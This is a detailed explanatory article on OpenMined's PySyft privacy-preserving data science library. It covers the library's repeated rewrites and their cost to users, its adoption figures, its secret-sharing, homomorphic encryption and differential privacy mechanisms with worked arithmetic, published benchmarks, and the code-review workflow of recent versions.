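# PySyft: OpenMined's library for computing on data its users cannot see

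## What PySyft is for and how it was rewritten

PySyft is an open-source Python library for analysing data or testing models that the owner will not hand over. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation with a large volunteer community, has developed it since 2017. In an early mission statement, which it reproduces in *Towards privacy with RStudio*, OpenMined objected that AI developers usually gather data in one place and a central authority ends up owning the model. The community wanted tools for AI with several owners, each of whom keeps control of their own part.

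That aim has stayed fairly constant, but the software has changed. The first PySyft trained neural networks on encrypted numbers, while the 2026 version passes scripts and results through a shared Google Drive.

### The problem and the techniques

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model that diagnoses a disease from brain scans. It has few patients with the disease, and most of them have the same subtype, so it needs scans from other hospitals, but privacy rules don't let the scans leave those hospitals. A statistics office with tax records faces the same problem as the holder of the data. Outsiders could learn something useful from the records, but once they have a copy, the office cannot take it back. PySyft calls the office the data owner and the outsider the data scientist. The data owner decides what anyone may compute, and the data scientist wants a result without receiving the data.

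Several techniques help, and they hide different things from different people.

Federated learning trains one model across several data owners. Each owner receives a copy of the model, trains it on local records and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. The server and the other owners never see the records, but OpenMined points out that unencrypted changes can still reveal a lot about them.

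Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Each party works on fragments that look random on their own. The inputs stay hidden as long as the parties follow the protocol and do not pool their fragments.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted values. A data owner can send encrypted records to someone else's computer, which processes them without being able to read the records or the result. Only the holder of the key can decrypt the result.

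A secure enclave is a processor environment whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the operator of the machine cannot read it. The hardware can also sign a report, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the distribution of a published result. Data owners usually achieve it by adding noise. It protects the people in the data from whoever reads the result, but the data owner still sees everything. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, measure the loss of privacy, and the privacy budget is the total loss a data owner will accept.

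Hiding the inputs of a computation does not limit what its output reveals. If two colleagues use secure multi-party computation to find their average salary, neither sees the other's number, but each can work it out from the average and their own salary. Similarly, an attacker who can only query a trained model can sometimes reconstruct part of its training data. Encryption does not prevent these leaks, but differential privacy limits them. A data owner can also limit them, less rigorously, by reading the code and checking the result before releasing it. Early versions of PySyft mostly focused on hiding inputs, while recent ones rely mainly on the data owner's review.

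### Six designs in nine years

| Version | Date | What the user does | What OpenMined dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2017 | Trains a neural network on homomorphically encrypted values | (first version) |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | about 2019–2020 | Writes PyTorch code that acts on remote or encrypted data | Homomorphic encryption as the core of the library; it returned as an option |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | late 2020 to spring 2021 | Links a notebook to the data owner's notebook through Duet | The 0.2 codebase and official support for it |
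| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6 announced November 2021 | Registers on a data owner's server and asks for privacy budget | Earlier versions, Duet tutorials included |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.9.2 in October 2024, 0.9.5 in February 2025 | Submits code to a server, where the data owner reviews it | The 0.7 interface, later the HAGrid deployment tool |
| 0.10 ("PySyft v2") | 2026 | Sends a script as a job through cloud storage | The 0.9 interface and the need to run a server |

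PySyft's public code repository dates from 18 July 2017, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. An early README (a repository's introductory page) survives in a copy of OpenMined's *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*. The goal was to let people train encrypted deep-learning models without being experts in encryption or deep learning.

By version 0.1, that goal had become less prominent. OpenMined now described PySyft as a library for federated learning, differential privacy and MPC inside PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework. Users wrote mostly ordinary PyTorch code, and PySyft forwarded the operations to other machines through local stand-ins called pointers. OpenMined did not explain the change in the README, but it was probably partly because training on encrypted data was slow. By 0.2.7, OpenMined had added homomorphic encryption back to the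 description, along with support for TensorFlow, Google's competing framework.

PySyft kept changing even within the 0.2 series. According to OpenMined's *Releases*, version 0.2.5 removed two types of tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers) and significantly changed the interface for multi-party protocols. Version 0.2.6 removed the class that held training settings, and 0.2.8 ended support for Python 3.6.

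OpenMined's *PySyft 0.3.0 Release Notes* call the new version a "complete rewrite" and direct newcomers to Duet, a tool that links two people's notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). OpenMined described Duet as a peer-to-peer tool that lets a data owner privately expose data to a data scientist. A signalling server helps the two computers connect, but their later traffic does not pass through it.

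OpenMined gave a broad reason for the rewrite in the 0.3.0 README. Most software libraries only compute on information their users own, on machines their users control, so people have to gather data in one place before they can work with it. Syft was meant to remove that requirement. This describes the project's purpose well, but 0.2 had the same purpose, and OpenMined did not explain in the README why it could not extend the old code.

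The rewrite also took time to match the features of the version it replaced. Version 0.2.8 had supported "model-centric" federated learning, in which a server hosts a model and devices connect to train it. OpenMined listed that feature as newly added in the first release candidate of 0.5, which dates from 1 April 2021, judging by its April Fools' Day greeting. Android phones could take part at that point, but the iPhone and browser libraries were still in development.

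PySyft then moved towards "data-centric" work, where the dataset stays on its owner's server and data scientists come to it. OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 2* again makes a medical case for this, arguing that hospitals that want better cancer screening need infrastructure for continuous collection, labelling and retraining, which a one-off exchange between two people does not provide. On 18 November 2021 OpenMined announced 0.6.0 as a data-centric library "for use in production", due in early December. Its features included registration on a data owner's server, requests for privacy budget and an accounting component for published results.

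Version 0.7 replaced the differential privacy engine, which had tracked privacy number by number. According to OpenMined's *Releases*, the new engine worked on whole tensors at a scale of a billion rows, and OpenMined thanked a team at Twitter for contributing to this work. For 0.8, the developers rebuilt the server component "from ground up". They said they wanted to support custom code, improve speed and make development easier. A data owner could now start a server inside a Python session and later move it to containers (packaged software that runs the same way on any machine).

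In PySyft 0.9, the server became the Datasite. OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* compares it to a website where visitors can download answers to questions about the files, but never the files themselves.

Running a server is demanding for a hospital's research office, though. For version 0.8.6, OpenMined recommended at least eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and it wrote its full installation instructions for users who already had a working cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The separate package in OpenMined's *Syft-client* instead moved datasets, code and results through storage that organisations already have, such as Google Drive, with "no new infrastructure required".

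Syft 0.10 succeeds that package and has the same selling point. In OpenMined's *PySyft v2*, the data scientist explores mock data (fake data with the same structure as the real data), writes a script and submits it as a job. The data owner approves the job, runs it and shares the output. Setup is lighter than before, but each side still needs its own Google account, and anyone working outside Google's hosted notebooks must first spend about 15 minutes creating an access token.

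Of all the stated reasons, this last one seems the most convincing. It names a concrete obstacle, the server, and removes it.

### What the rewrites cost users

Users of 0.2 were the first to be left behind, and OpenMined gave them conflicting information about support. In the release notes for 0.3.0, it promised "some support" for 0.2 and help over Slack with upgrading. In the README for the same version, it ruled out official support and pointed to a branch that held the old code.

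Learning materials became obsolete next. OpenMined announced 0.6.0 in a deprecation notice that it placed at the top of older blog posts. The notice warned readers that anything they had built with the earlier version was "unlikely to work". It appeared on the Duet demonstration, a speech-recognition tutorial, a summary of a deep-learning lecture and even the general explainer "What is Federated Learning?". OpenMined had demonstrated Duet in September 2020 and made it the recommended starting point for 0.3, but the tutorial was obsolete fourteen months after the demonstration.

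After that, almost every release brought a deprecation. Version 0.7 deprecated 0.6, 0.8 deprecated 0.7, and 0.8.1 deprecated 0.8 despite few changes to the public interface. When 0.8.1 came out, the notebooks for OpenMined's own third course still required 0.7, which was already deprecated. HAGrid, the tool for installing servers, became a dependency of the library in 0.8.0, and OpenMined had deprecated it too by 0.8.6. Version 0.9.2 still required the client and server to run the same version, which is awkward for a system meant to connect separate institutions because neither side can upgrade alone.

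The move to 0.10 is the sharpest break, because the new library kept the old name. The install command OpenMined had long recommended fetches the newest stable release, so a project written for 0.9 that runs it today gets a library with a different interface. OpenMined tells anyone who depends on the old library to pin a version below 0.10, which stops the installer from fetching the new one.

Pinning keeps old code running, but it also leaves a security flaw in place. An entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Syft package* (2026) reports that servers running 0.9.5 or earlier are open to remote code execution. PySyft did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and once the data owner approved the code, it ran inside the server's own process. Since 0.9.5 is the last stable release in the old line, people who follow the advice to pin and still run a server are running vulnerable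 software.

Some of these users do seem to exist. Version 0.2.9 ranked second among all versions over the latest quarter on the download counter pepy.tech's *syft* page, with 4.4 percent of downloads, and 0.2.3 and 0.2.4 were also in the top eight. This is weak evidence of real projects, because old courses and forgotten automated tests could account for many of these downloads.

OpenMined never presented PySyft as finished software. Up to version 0.2.7, it warned people in the README not to protect data with the code at all and asked them to come back in a couple of months. Version 0.3.0 was an "early beta". From 0.7 onwards, OpenMined warned in the release notes that Syft was not ready for pilots on private data without its help, and the warning was still there in 0.9.1, as ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysyft* shows. OpenMined's promise of a production library in late 2021 is harder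 to excuse, because it withdrew the promise in the next version's notes. By 0.9.2, which Snyk dates to 30 October 2024, the developers had begun to take upgrades seriously and added tests for moving stored data from one version to the next. SourceForge (2025), which mirrors the files, dates 0.9.5 to 13 February 2025, and the next design abandoned that version's interface.

### Stars, contributors and actual use

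PySyft is a success by the usual signs of popularity. On 23 August 2025 it had 9,771 stars and 1,999 forks (copies made by other people) on GitHub, which hosts its code. ecosyste.ms' *pysyft* lists 493 code contributors over the project's life. In *Bridging communities*, Ostrowski, Ingerman and Vala (2022) praised its "vibrant community" when they announced a collaboration between OpenMined and Google's federated learning framework. According to OpenMined's *PySyft Cracks Top 10 List of Most Popular Open-Source AI Libraries*, a 2024 report by the industry group OpenUK ranked PySyft ninth in the United Kingdom.

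Starring a project takes one click, however, and doesn't require installing it, and the star stays until its owner removes it. The total is more misleading for PySyft than for most projects, because it still includes people who starred PySyft in 2018, when it was an encrypted deep-learning library, and it is now a quite different program. ecosyste.ms recorded only 336 new stars in the last year of its data, so nearly all of the 9,771 came earlier.

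The contributor count also overstates how many people worked on PySyft, because it includes bots and counts the lead developer, Madhava Jay, twice under different email addresses. The five most active accounts made about 44 percent of all 24,630 commits (recorded changes to the code). In the year to May 2025, 28 accounts contributed.

Measures closer to actual use are much smaller. In one month of 2025, ecosyste.ms counted 5,971 downloads of syft and found no other published package that depended on it. The higher figures from pepy.tech, 15,897 downloads in thirty days and 1.07 million in all, include automated traffic. About 70 percent of the latest quarter's downloads were spread over more than 300 minor versions, at roughly 80 each, which looks more like machines copying the whole archive than people choosing a library. Perhaps the strongest sign of low use is how few problems were reported.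 Software that many people run every day tends to draw more than the nine issues opened on GitHub in the year to August 2025, which came from seven accounts, one of them a core developer's.

Development of the old design had stopped by then. An automated check on 11 August 2025, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days and scored the project 0 out of 10 for maintenance. The main branch had not changed since early May. A data owner who had installed a Datasite server that spring was therefore already running software with no visible maintenance. This isn't good evidence about OpenMined's activity as a whole, because syft-client was developed as a separate package and went through more than a hundred small releases.

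## Running PyTorch on remote and encrypted data

From 2018 until the 0.3 rewrite, PySyft ran PyTorch code on other people's machines, or on numbers that no single machine could read. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked.

### Tensors on someone else's machine

PyTorch keeps data and model weights in tensors, and training a neural network is a series of operations on them. PySyft overrides those operations, so when a user adds two tensors, PySyft receives the call first and determines where and how the addition happens.

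PySyft runs PyTorch operations on remote and encrypted data by attaching a chain of objects to each tensor. The PyTorch tensor is the head of the chain. Each object below it represents a state of the data, such as being on another machine, or a transformation, such as conversion to whole numbers. An operation enters at the head and passes down the chain until it reaches an object that can carry it out. For an ordinary tensor, that object is a LocalTensor, which calls the native PyTorch operation.

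The chain changes when the user sends the tensor away:

```
x = torch.tensor([1, 2, 3])
p = x.send(hospital)
q = p + p
result = q.get()
```

The second line moves the tensor and its whole chain to the hospital's machine. An empty tensor stays behind, with a pointer below it that records who holds the data and where. When the third line runs, the pointer forwards the command and the hospital's machine does the addition. The data scientist receives a pointer to the sum and has to call `get()` to retrieve the actual numbers.

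In this toy example the data scientist owned the numbers to begin with. In real federated learning the records are already on their owners' machines, and the model travels instead. With two hospitals, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The data scientist sends a copy of the model to each hospital and keeps pointers to both copies.
2. Through the pointers, the data scientist tells each hospital's machine to run its copy on local scans, compute the error and adjust the weights.
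3. The data scientist calls `get()` on both models.
4. The data scientist averages the weights and starts the next round with the result.

The scans never move, but the data scientist sees each hospital's separate weights in step 3, and those can leak information about the scans. Ryffel and colleagues also describe no approval step for `get()`, so nothing in the published design stops a data scientist from calling it on the scans. The design suited partners who already trusted each other, or researchers simulating such partners.

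PySyft calls each participating machine a worker and has a built-in mode for simulating workers. These virtual workers all run on the same computer and exchange the same commands as real workers, but without a network. Networked workers communicate through sockets (ordinary network connections) or WebSockets, which also work from browser tabs. Many published results for PySyft come from virtual workers, so they leave out network delays.

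### Arithmetic on secret shares

To hide the numbers as well, Ryffel and colleagues added SPDZ, a multi-party protocol based on additive secret sharing. PySyft splits a number into random-looking shares that add up to it modulo a fixed number, meaning that only the remainder after dividing the sum by that fixed number matters.

With a modulus of 101 (real systems use much larger ones), the number x = 6 can become the shares 40 and 67, because they add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 101. Someone who holds only the 40 learns nothing about x, since the other share could be any number from 0 to 100. In the same way, y = 7 can become 90 and 18.

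Addition is easy because each party adds its own shares. The first party adds 40 and 90 and gets 29 modulo 101. The second adds 67 and 18 and gets 85. These results sum to 114, which is 13 modulo 101, the same as 6 + 7. This is enough to average model weights without revealing any individual hospital's weights.

Multiplication is harder, because neither party can compute the product from its own shares. They need a triple: three secret numbers a, b and c, with c = ab, that a supplier generates in advance and splits into shares. Suppose the supplier hands out these shares:

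| Number | Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 40 | 67 |
| y | 7 | 90 | 18 |
| a | 5 | 20 | 86 |
| b | 9 | 50 | 60 |
| c | 45 | 70 | 76 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and announces the results. The first party announces 20 and 40, and the second announces −19 and −42. By adding these, both learn that x − a = 1 and y − b = −2. They learn nothing about x or y, because a and b are random and neither party knows them.

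Write d for x − a and e for y − b. Then

$$xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.$$

Each party can compute its part of the right-hand side. The first computes 70 + 1 × 50 − 2 × 20, adds de = −2, and gets 78. The second leaves out de, so that it counts only once, and computes 76 + 1 × 60 − 2 × 86 = −36, which is 65 modulo 101. The shares 78 and 65 add up to 143, which is 42 modulo 101, the product of 6 and 7.

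The parties need a fresh triple for every multiplication. If they hid two values with the same a, the announced numbers would reveal the difference between the values.

Model weights are usually fractions, while SPDZ works on whole numbers. PySyft therefore adds a fixed-precision object to the chain, which stores each fraction as a whole number and records where the decimal point goes. With four decimal places, 1.5 becomes 15,000 and 2.25 becomes 22,500. Their product, 337,500,000, has eight decimal places, so the parties must drop four digits to get 33,750, which represents 3.375. In PySyft each party dropped the digits from its own share, and two separately rounded shares don't always add up to the correctly rounded total. *AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason encrypted models sometimes lost a little accuracy.

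One of the method's more serious limits was that both parties had to trust the supplier of the triples. *A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach, 2020) describes PySyft as a system for two parties plus a trusted "crypto provider". If that provider told the first party that a = 5, the first party could add the announced 1 and learn that x = 6.

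PySyft also had no defence against a party that cheats. If the second party reported 66 instead of 65, the answer would be 43 and nobody would notice. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 and suggested adding authentication codes, which expose altered shares.

Finally, neural networks also use operations other than addition and multiplication. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, but a party can't tell from its share whether the underlying number is negative. The 2018 version instead used a polynomial approximation of another function, the sigmoid. It also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, with averaging. Data scientists therefore often had to redesign a network before encrypting it. By the time of the 2020 comparison, PySyft had added a second protocol, SecureNN, which could compute ReLU but required more messages between the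 parties.

### Homomorphic encryption and TenSEAL

OpenMined had started with a different technique. In March 2017 Andrew Trask, later a co-author of the PySyft paper, published a tutorial on training a homomorphically encrypted neural network. *A method for "locking up" a computer super intelligence* (2017) reproduces the tutorial's summary. The technique protected the model rather than the people in the data. The network's weights were encrypted, so a thief could not use it and nobody could read its predictions without the key, but it learned from unencrypted data.

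Trask also started two libraries for particular encryption schemes, *PyYASHE* and *PyAono*, under the username iamtrask. Trask archived both on 10 December 2017, citing a change of strategy, and directed contributors to PySyft.

Homomorphic encryption returned to PySyft in spring 2020, in the later 0.2 releases. OpenMined's *Homomorphic Encryption in PySyft with SEAL and PyTorch* introduces TenSEAL, a library that extends Microsoft's encryption library SEAL to tensors. PySyft supported two schemes at the time, according to OpenMined's *What is Homomorphic Encryption?*. Paillier is fast but can only add encrypted numbers. CKKS can also multiply them, though only a limited number of times in a row.

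TenSEAL became a separate library. In *TenSEAL*, Benaissa, Retiat and colleagues (2021) tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The user encrypted the image, but the server could read the model it ran. This was the reverse of the protection in the 2017 tutorial.

Their network had one convolutional layer, which scans the image through small windows, and two ordinary layers. It correctly classified 97.4 percent of encrypted images and 97.7 percent of unencrypted ones. Classifying one image took 0.89 seconds on a 16-core cloud machine and 1.46 seconds on an 8-core one. Generating the keys beforehand took about a second. The user and server exchanged only 427 KB.

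This is a good result for a very small network, but the method does not extend easily to large ones. The encryption settings allowed six multiplications, and a deeper network needs more. Benaissa and colleagues replaced the usual activation functions with squaring, because CKKS can only evaluate polynomials. The user also had to arrange the image into convolution windows before encrypting it, so that the whole image would fit into one encrypted value. The server can't easily rearrange the encrypted result, so a second convolutional layer was impossible with this method.

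### Tests of speed and reliability

Ryffel and colleagues, who developed PySyft, published its first timings. They trained a small network for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on Boston Housing, a standard table of house prices. Plain PyTorch took 0.22 seconds. PySyft took 10.1 seconds with virtual workers (46 times as long) and 14.6 seconds with socket workers (66 times as long). Adding differential privacy raised the virtual-worker time to 15.3 seconds. They saw the same slowdown on a diabetes dataset with 768 rows.

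Neither dataset requires much computation, so most of the measured time was probably spent passing commands through PySyft's chains. The ratio would probably be lower for a large neural network, where each command takes longer to run. However, the socket workers ran in browser tabs on one computer, and communication between separate computers would have added delays.

In the 2020 comparison, Haralampieva and colleagues measured only encrypted prediction. They trained three networks without encryption, then used four libraries to classify one image at a time, averaging the results over 20 runs. Two networks classified MNIST digits, and the third, deeper one classified blood cell images by whether they showed malaria.

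| Library | Protection | Simple digit network | Convolutional digit network | Malaria network | Traffic per malaria image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | None | 0.0002 s | 0.0003 s | 0.0011 s | None |
| PySyft | MPC | 0.5 s | 0.66 s | 8.26 s | 39 MB |
| CrypTen | MPC | 0.043 s | 0.035 s | 0.25 s | 8 MB |
| TF-Trusted | Secure enclave | 0.14 s | 0.12 s | 0.14 s | Not reported |
| HE-Transformer | Homomorphic encryption | 15.4 s | 12.6 s | 549 s | 56,704 MB |

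None of the libraries reduced accuracy. PySyft was much faster than HE-Transformer, but 12 to 33 times slower than CrypTen, which uses the same general technique and also works with PyTorch. Haralampieva and colleagues attributed the gap to how the two libraries package and send messages, so PySyft's slowness came at least partly from its implementation. OpenMined published a post on integrating CrypTen into PySyft that July.

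The figures probably overstate PySyft's performance, because it ran on virtual workers. The comparison was also not entirely independent, since Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach co-wrote both it and the 2018 PySyft paper. The homomorphic encryption result came from HE-Transformer, so it is weak evidence about TenSEAL, a different library. Haralampieva and colleagues expected a purpose-built protocol to do much better than HE-Transformer's automatic conversion. TenSEAL's sub-second MNIST result is consistent with that, although the network and hardware were different.

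*An Experiment Study on Federated Learning Testbed* (Shen and Xue, 2021), from the University of New South Wales, tested federated training without encryption. It adapted an OpenMined tutorial in which a network learns to guess a person's language from their surname, with 20,074 surnames split between two workers. Over five runs, training averaged 7 minutes 19 seconds with virtual workers and 101 minutes 23 seconds with WebSocket workers, even though everything ran on one machine. Each worker sent and received about 3.3 GB, although the dataset was only 10 MB.

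Much of that traffic came from the test's settings. Each worker returned its 330 KB model after every surname, 10,000 times in all. Returning it after every hundred surnames would have cut the model traffic to about 33 MB, though Shen and Xue did not test how this would affect accuracy. But part of the delay came from PySyft's design, because the server sent a separate instruction for each training step and waited for the reply.

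Shen and Xue also found that the setup did not encrypt models in transit, so an outsider with access to the connection could read them and perhaps infer something about the training data.

The reported memory errors are less serious than they sound. *From Distributed Machine Learning to Federated Learning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that PySyft "may generate 'out of memory' errors". Most of the paper's writers worked at Baidu, which develops a competing framework, PaddleFL. The warning traces back to *Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks for IoT* (Kholod, Yanaki and colleagues, 2020), which tested five frameworks on a deliberately weak virtual machine with 6.5 GB of memory. PySyft ran out of memory on one of three datasets, sensor readings from two dump trucks. It finished on car data, where it was the slowest framework, and on chest X-rays, where its accuracy was about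 10 percent below plain PyTorch's.

The 0.2 series of PySyft could be deployed across several machines. In *A Novel Optimized Asynchronous Federated Learning Framework*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) connected five Raspberry Pi computers and two laptops with PySyft 0.2.4. Kholod and colleagues also concluded that such a deployment was impossible, but they may have been looking at the 0.3 rewrite, since they describe PyTorch support as only planned.

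### Research built on the early design

Researchers mostly used PySyft as a base and replaced the parts that limited them. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used it to connect machines but wrote their own rule for which devices should upload their models in each round, which roughly halved the number of uploads.

AriaNN tackled the problem of comparisons by replacing the protocol for them with function secret sharing, which splits a function into shares instead of a number. It still used PySyft for fixed-precision numbers and for computing gradients. Suppose two parties hold shares of y and need to test whether y ≤ 0. They add a random mask α, also held in shares, and reveal only the sum, y + α. Each party then applies its share of a secret function to the sum, testing whether it is at most α. The two outputs are shares of the answer, and neither party learns y or the answer itself. This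 takes one round of messages, while one earlier system needed seven.

With this method, Ryffel and colleagues ran ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on encrypted photographs in about 20 seconds per image, plus 10 seconds of preparation, using ordinary processors and a fast local network. Training was much slower. LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, took 42 hours to train for ten epochs on MNIST and reached 99.2 percent accuracy, compared with 99.3 percent without encryption. Larger networks could not finish training in a reasonable time. AriaNN also still needed a trusted supplier, this time for the function shares.

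AriaNN also has a federated version, which *FuSeFL* (2025) describes in its account of earlier encrypted systems. The server and each client hold one share of the model, and one client collects and averages the others' shares, so no party sees the complete model during training.

In *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis*, Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2020) introduced PriMIA, an extension of PySyft that applies these techniques to medical imaging. They used it to train a ResNet-18 on children's chest X-rays across three machines, with MPC combining the updates. The model sorted X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. It classified 88 percent of 145 clinical images correctly, while two radiologists each scored 79 percent.

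The comparison with radiologists reveals little about PySyft, because an identical model trained in one place did slightly better still, at 90 percent. The small gap between the two models is more useful, since it suggests that federated training and encryption reduce accuracy only slightly. But with 145 images, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The training images also came from a public dataset, so PriMIA did not show that hospitals would train on their private records this way.

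Ziller and colleagues also tried to reconstruct X-rays from the models with a known attack. The reconstructions were worst for the securely trained model, and none was usable. This suggests that the models resist that attack, but doesn't guarantee that they resist others. A later paper, *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), describes PriMIA as including differential privacy, which does set a formal limit on privacy loss.

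*PyVertical* (Romanini, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) addressed the case where several organisations hold different facts about the same people, which ordinary federated learning does not cover. It first matched the records with private set intersection, a protocol that reveals which entries two lists share and nothing else about them. Each data owner then ran the first layers of a neural network on its own columns and sent the output to the data scientist. The data scientist joined the outputs, ran the remaining layers, and sent each owner the corrections it needed to adjust its part.

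Romanini and colleagues tested this by cutting MNIST digits in half and giving the left and right halves to different owners. Training worked, but they call the experiment a proof of concept, and it assumed that everyone followed the protocol. The data scientist also learned which IDs the datasets had in common, which could be sensitive if the datasets were patient lists, for example.

### What is left in current PySyft

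Very little of this design remains in PySyft itself. In version 0.10 the data scientist submits a complete script, so there is no tensor chain and no pointer that forwards individual operations. The script can use PyTorch, which the data owner's machine runs as ordinary PyTorch.

Some functions continue as separate packages. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists TenSEAL and a private set intersection library under Trask's account, separately from syft. OpenMined's website also lists syft-flwr, its federated learning tool, separately from PySyft. Secret sharing seems to have no successor, since no package description on Trask's account mentions it.

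*Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, a review from November 2025, still describes PySyft as a notable federated learning framework that works with PyTorch to train complex models. That description is out of date, because the current version is a tool for submitting scripts.

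## Sending code to the data and controlling what comes out

With pointers, a data scientist ran operations one at a time on another organisation's machine. From version 0.8, the data scientist sent a whole program instead, which the data owner could read before it ran. OpenMined called such a program a code request up to version 0.9 and calls it a job in 0.10.

### A job from start to finish

The example that OpenMined gives for 0.10 uses a dataset named "census". The data owner first accepts the data scientist as a collaborator, then registers a private file and a mock file under that name. The data scientist receives only the mock file and writes a script against it. Stripped down, the script looks like this:

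```
path = sy.resolve_dataset_file_path("census")
text = open(path).read()
json.dump({"length": len(text)}, open("outputs/result.json", "w"))
```

The first line looks up the dataset by name. It finds the private file when the script runs as a job on the owner's machine, so the data scientist doesn't need to know where that file is. The data scientist submits the script, and the owner approves it and then runs it with a second command. The data scientist receives `result.json`, which contains a single number, the length of the private text.

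The owner has to supply the mock file, which OpenMined describes as filled with random values. These values are safe to share, but they may lack the irregularities of real records, such as a missing birth date or an age typed as a word. A script can therefore run on the mock data but crash on the private file, and the data scientist then has to fix it without seeing the record that caused the crash.

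OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* describes the workflow as of 2024, in which the data owner reviews the code before it runs and the result before it is released. In the 0.10 example, the owner reviews only the code, and then one command runs the approved jobs and shares their outputs. Sharing is an option in that command, so an owner can presumably leave it off and read the results first, but a newcomer who copies the example will release them unread.

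### What the owner has to run

This workflow barely changed between 0.8 and 0.10, but the equipment did.

In versions 0.8 and 0.9, the data owner ran a server that data scientists logged in to, and the most cautious setup needed two. *A New Model for International, Privacy-Preserving Data Science* (Mitchell, 2024) describes how the US Census Bureau used PySyft with a "low-side" server that outsiders could find and a "high-side" server on a restricted network for the private data. If the two servers are not connected, an employee has to carry code and results between them. This separation is a strong barrier against intruders, but it requires an IT department, and every request takes some staff time.

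In late 2024 OpenMined tried a lighter approach with *SyftBox*. The user installs a small program that keeps a folder on their computer in sync through a central server. The owner no longer has to administer a server, which in the example is run by OpenMined.

Version 0.10 replaces that server with Google Drive. The owner's computer can be off when a job arrives, because the files wait in Drive until the next sync. OpenMined also mentions Microsoft 365 and direct connections between computers, but lists only Google Drive as working today. The private file stays on the owner's machine, while mock data, scripts and approved results pass through Google's storage. Users can sign and encrypt this traffic, but a hospital that bans patient-derived results from outside clouds may still find using Google's storage harder to accept than the cost of a server.

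The job also runs on the owner's machine. For syft-client, the package that preceded 0.10, OpenMined promised "sandboxed Python virtual environments". In the feature list for 0.10, OpenMined dropped that promise and wrote only that jobs wait for approval. The difference may be small in practice, since a virtual environment separates installed packages and doesn't by itself stop a script from reading other files.

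### What a reviewer can miss

If the last line of the census script saved `text` instead of `len(text)`, the output would be the whole private dataset. Anyone who reads Python would notice that in a three-line script. In a real analysis of several hundred lines, the same leak could go unnoticed in a log file or in the weights of a trained model. OpenMined says that at PySyft's highest security setting, no outside code accesses private data without employees "observing every line", but those employees may not understand every line they observe.

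Code can reveal one person's data even when the reviewer understands it perfectly. Suppose one job returns the average income of 100 people, which is 40,000. A second job returns the average for the same group without one resident, which is 39,800. The totals are 4,000,000 and 3,940,200, so the missing resident earns 59,800. Each job looks harmless on its own, so to catch the problem, the reviewer would have to compare every new job with all the earlier ones, including those from other data scientists who might pool their results.

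Manual review also makes researchers wait and takes up owners' time, as OpenMined concedes. OpenMined proposes privacy techniques that would let owners approve some requests automatically. The most relevant is differential privacy.

### Differential privacy, from 2018 to 0.10

Differential privacy defeats the subtraction above by adding noise to each answer. Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into a result, and two datasets x and y that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

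$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} P[M(y) \in S] + \delta.$$

With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so one person's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. With ε = 4, the factor is about 55, which is a much weaker guarantee.

In the income example, suppose the owner caps incomes at 100,000. One person can then shift an average over 100 people by about 1,000 at most. A common method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise whose typical size is that maximum shift divided by ε, or 2,000 when ε = 0.5. The averages are still useful, but an attacker who multiplies them by about 100 to recover the totals also multiplies the noise, so the estimate of the resident's income is off by roughly 200,000.

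An attacker who could repeat a query forever would average away the noise, so the privacy loss from each answer has to count toward a total. Two answers at ε = 0.5 have a combined privacy loss of at most 1. Software that enforces a privacy budget tracks this total and refuses any query that would push it past the owner's limit.

Training a model is harder to protect because it uses the data repeatedly. In the 2018 version of PySyft, Ryffel and colleagues first clipped the gradient, the list of numbers that determines how the model changes, and then added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Both steps ran on the data owner's machine. With a length limit of 1, clipping reduces the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). This keeps the gradient's direction but limits how much an unusual record can change the model. A higher limit preserves more of the gradient but requires more noise.

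They tested this on the two small datasets from their speed tests, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| ε | Boston Housing, mean squared error | Pima Diabetes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| No privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |

On the housing data, privacy seems to reduce accuracy moderately. The prices are in thousands of dollars, so these errors mean that predictions are typically off by about $5,400 at ε = 0.5 and $4,900 without privacy.

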